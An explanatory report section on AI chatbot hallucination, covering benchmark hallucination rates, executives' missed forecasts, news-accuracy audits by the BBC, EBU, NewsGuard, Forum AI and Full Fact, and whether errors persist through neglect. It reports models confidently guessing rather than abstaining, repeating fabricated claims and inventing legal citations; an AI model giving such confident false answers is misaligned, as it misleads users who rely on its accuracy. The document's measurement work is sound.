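The two companies' next models were both more capable than the ones they replaced, but only OpenAI's made fewer errors. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 raised accuracy to 67%, then the highest on the test, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate rose by nine points to 73% because it attempted more questions. Its wrong answers rose from about 22% to 24% of questions, which cancelled out the accuracy gain in the net score. OpenAI's Astra was four points more accurate than Sol and had a hallucination rate of 51%,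 down from Sol's 92%, so wrong answers halved between two models released eight weeks apart.

In mathematics, a stronger model can often find its own mistake. In an example that OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 Instant, a user asks it to check a solution to √(*x* + 7) = *x* − 1. The model first approves the solution, *x* = 3. It then substitutes 3 into the equation, sees that the two sides differ, finds the faulty line of algebra and derives the right answer, (3 + √33)/2. GPT-5.3 Instant also noticed that 3 fails, but its algebra wasn't good enough to correct the error, and it wrongly concluded that the equation has no real solution.

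### Forecasts and their dates

Several company heads have predicted when hallucination would stop being a serious problem. In June 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the problem would be much better in a year and a half to two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it by then (O'Brien 2023). That period ended between December 2024 and June 2025. Models had improved by then, so the first part of his forecast is arguable, but the second part was wrong. OpenAI itself was still discussing hallucination in April 2025, when it reported that its newest models hallucinated more.

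In the same month as Altman's remark, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, wrote on Twitter that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. The Decoder reported that the best net score was 13 and that only four of 40 models scored above zero. Those questions were deliberately obscure, and the best models came close to Suleyman's forecast on easier tests such as LongFact. But journalists still found major inaccuracies in a fifth of chatbots' answers about the news that year, so the forecast failed for ordinary use too.

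Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2024 that hallucination was solvable if a model had to look up every answer before giving it. Looking up answers works well for short recorded facts, but it worked much less well in HalluHard, where models with web search still often cited papers that didn't support their claims. In November 2024 Huang was more cautious and said that answers people could largely trust were several years away, a period that has not clearly ended.

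In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that models probably hallucinated less than people, though in more surprising ways, and that the comparison depended on the measure. To test this, researchers would have to give people and models the same questions, freedom to abstain and access to sources. AA-Omniscience reports no human score, and on its obscure questions most people would have to abstain almost every time to keep their error rate low.

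Reducing errors took longer than Altman and Suleyman, who both had an interest in solving the problem, had expected. Their missed deadlines don't show that reducing errors is harder than increasing capability.

### Errors in everyday use

Tests with fixed questions measure progress better than audits of chatbots do, but audits are closer to what users see. In December 2024, BBC journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which could consult the BBC's website, questions about the news. Tech.co's *Study* reports that about half of the answers had significant problems and a fifth contained clear factual errors.

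The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then ran a much larger study of the same four assistants. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 media organisations in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) treats this as the share of wrong answers, but the journalists also marked answers down for poor sourcing, missing context and opinion presented as fact. The newsletter Popular Information reports that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

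About a fifth of the answers in each study had factual problems. The studies used different questions, languages and settings, so the assistants may still have improved. The larger study used the free versions of the assistants.

Audits by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, have the same limitation. NewsGuard asks chatbots about false claims spreading online. In September 2025, Euronews (2025) reported on an audit in which about one answer in three was false. Several chatbots repeated a fabricated report that the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu had compared his compatriots to a flock of sheep. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% in January 2026. That round used only ten claims, so a different choice of claims could explain the fall.

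In May 2026, the start-up Forum AI published a study of more than 3,100 questions about politics, health and other news topics. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. For xAI's Grok, the figure was nearly 52%. Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, and even one small error in a long answer counted against it, so the 36% can't be compared with the BBC's figure of one fifth.

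Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran the most useful study for tracking change over time. From mid-July 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* calls the overall picture "mixed". Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods around the more sensitive civic questions. But some models presented old figures as current, or rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

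TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (roughly, "five AI chatbots put to an accuracy test") reports that on 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude also sometimes gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, which was the rate until it rose to £9.95 in June 2025. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models correctly answered 2025 on some days and wrongly answered 2022 on others.

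Gemini made a subtler mistake on 4 August, when it put the number of migrants who had arrived by small boat in the first half of the year at 12,210. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the people who arrived on 1 August. There was no missing fact for a search tool to supply, and the calculation showed no obvious sign of a mistake.

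Many people also use much weaker models than the best ones available. GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default in May 2026, scored 143.6 on Epoch's index. That was 18 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, and the best models had passed 143.6 by March 2025. Error rates in everyday use may therefore trail those of the best models by a year or more, even if progress carries over fully.

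The number of errors can rise while the error rate falls if use grows fast enough. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 documents written with AI in one year, and 1% contain an invented citation. The next year they file 100,000, and 0.3% do. The rate has fallen by 70%, but the number of bad filings has tripled, from 100 to 300. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with material that AI invented. Its total can only rise as courts decide more cases, and it will rise faster if judges and opposing lawyers check citations more carefully. The database covers only the harm that reaches the courts. To work out an error rate, someone would also need to know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and how many invented citations nobody noticed.

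In a separate trial, Full Fact collected 39 major chatbot errors over five months. The list shows that such errors still occur and what they look like, but it can't be used to estimate how often they occur, because nobody counted the correct answers.

### Neglect or resistance

Errors may persist because developers put capability first and spent only their remaining effort on accuracy, or because they tried hard to reduce errors and found it difficult.

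OpenAI's record gives some support to the view that errors persisted because of neglect. In September 2025 it urged the field to penalise confident errors, but over the next ten months the hallucination rate of its flagship models on AA-Omniscience rose from 81% to 92%. The rate then fell to 51% with a single release, Astra. Such a sudden drop would be less likely if OpenAI had already been trying hard to reduce these errors, although it may have been working on them throughout and succeeded only then.

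Campbell Brown, the head of Forum AI and a former news executive at Meta, also leans towards neglect as the explanation. She told the Straits Times that poor results might lead developers to prioritise questions about the news as much as they already prioritise mathematics and coding. But answers in those two fields are easier to score automatically, so developers may have favoured them partly because progress was easier, as well as because customers paid for it.

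There is also evidence that errors are hard to remove. Accuracy has been a selling point since at least 2023, and OpenAI put it first in its announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant. A company that could cheaply remove most false statements from a product used by hundreds of millions of people would have good commercial reason to. Models also still rarely abstain in ordinary use. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, used 22,000 prompts to compare chatbots' answers about public services with official sources. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the models rarely responded that they didn't know an answer, and that smaller models often did as well as larger ones.

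Whether errors persist because developers neglect them or because they are hard to fix probably depends on the kind of error. Developers seem to have neglected guessing at short facts, since Google and OpenAI each cut it sharply within a year with models that kept or gained capability elsewhere. They seem to have neglected out-of-date benefit rates too, since the right figure is on a government website and Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, is asking only that models check such sources. Errors buried in long, well-cited answers and calculations that are off by one day seem harder to fix. Avoiding them takes careful reading and reasoning at every step, and developers already work hard on both to make models more capable.

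Full Fact plans further rounds over the next year. If stale figures disappear from the answers but subtle mistakes like Gemini's remain, that would support this division. If both persist while developers visibly work on them, the argument that errors persist because of neglect would be much weaker.
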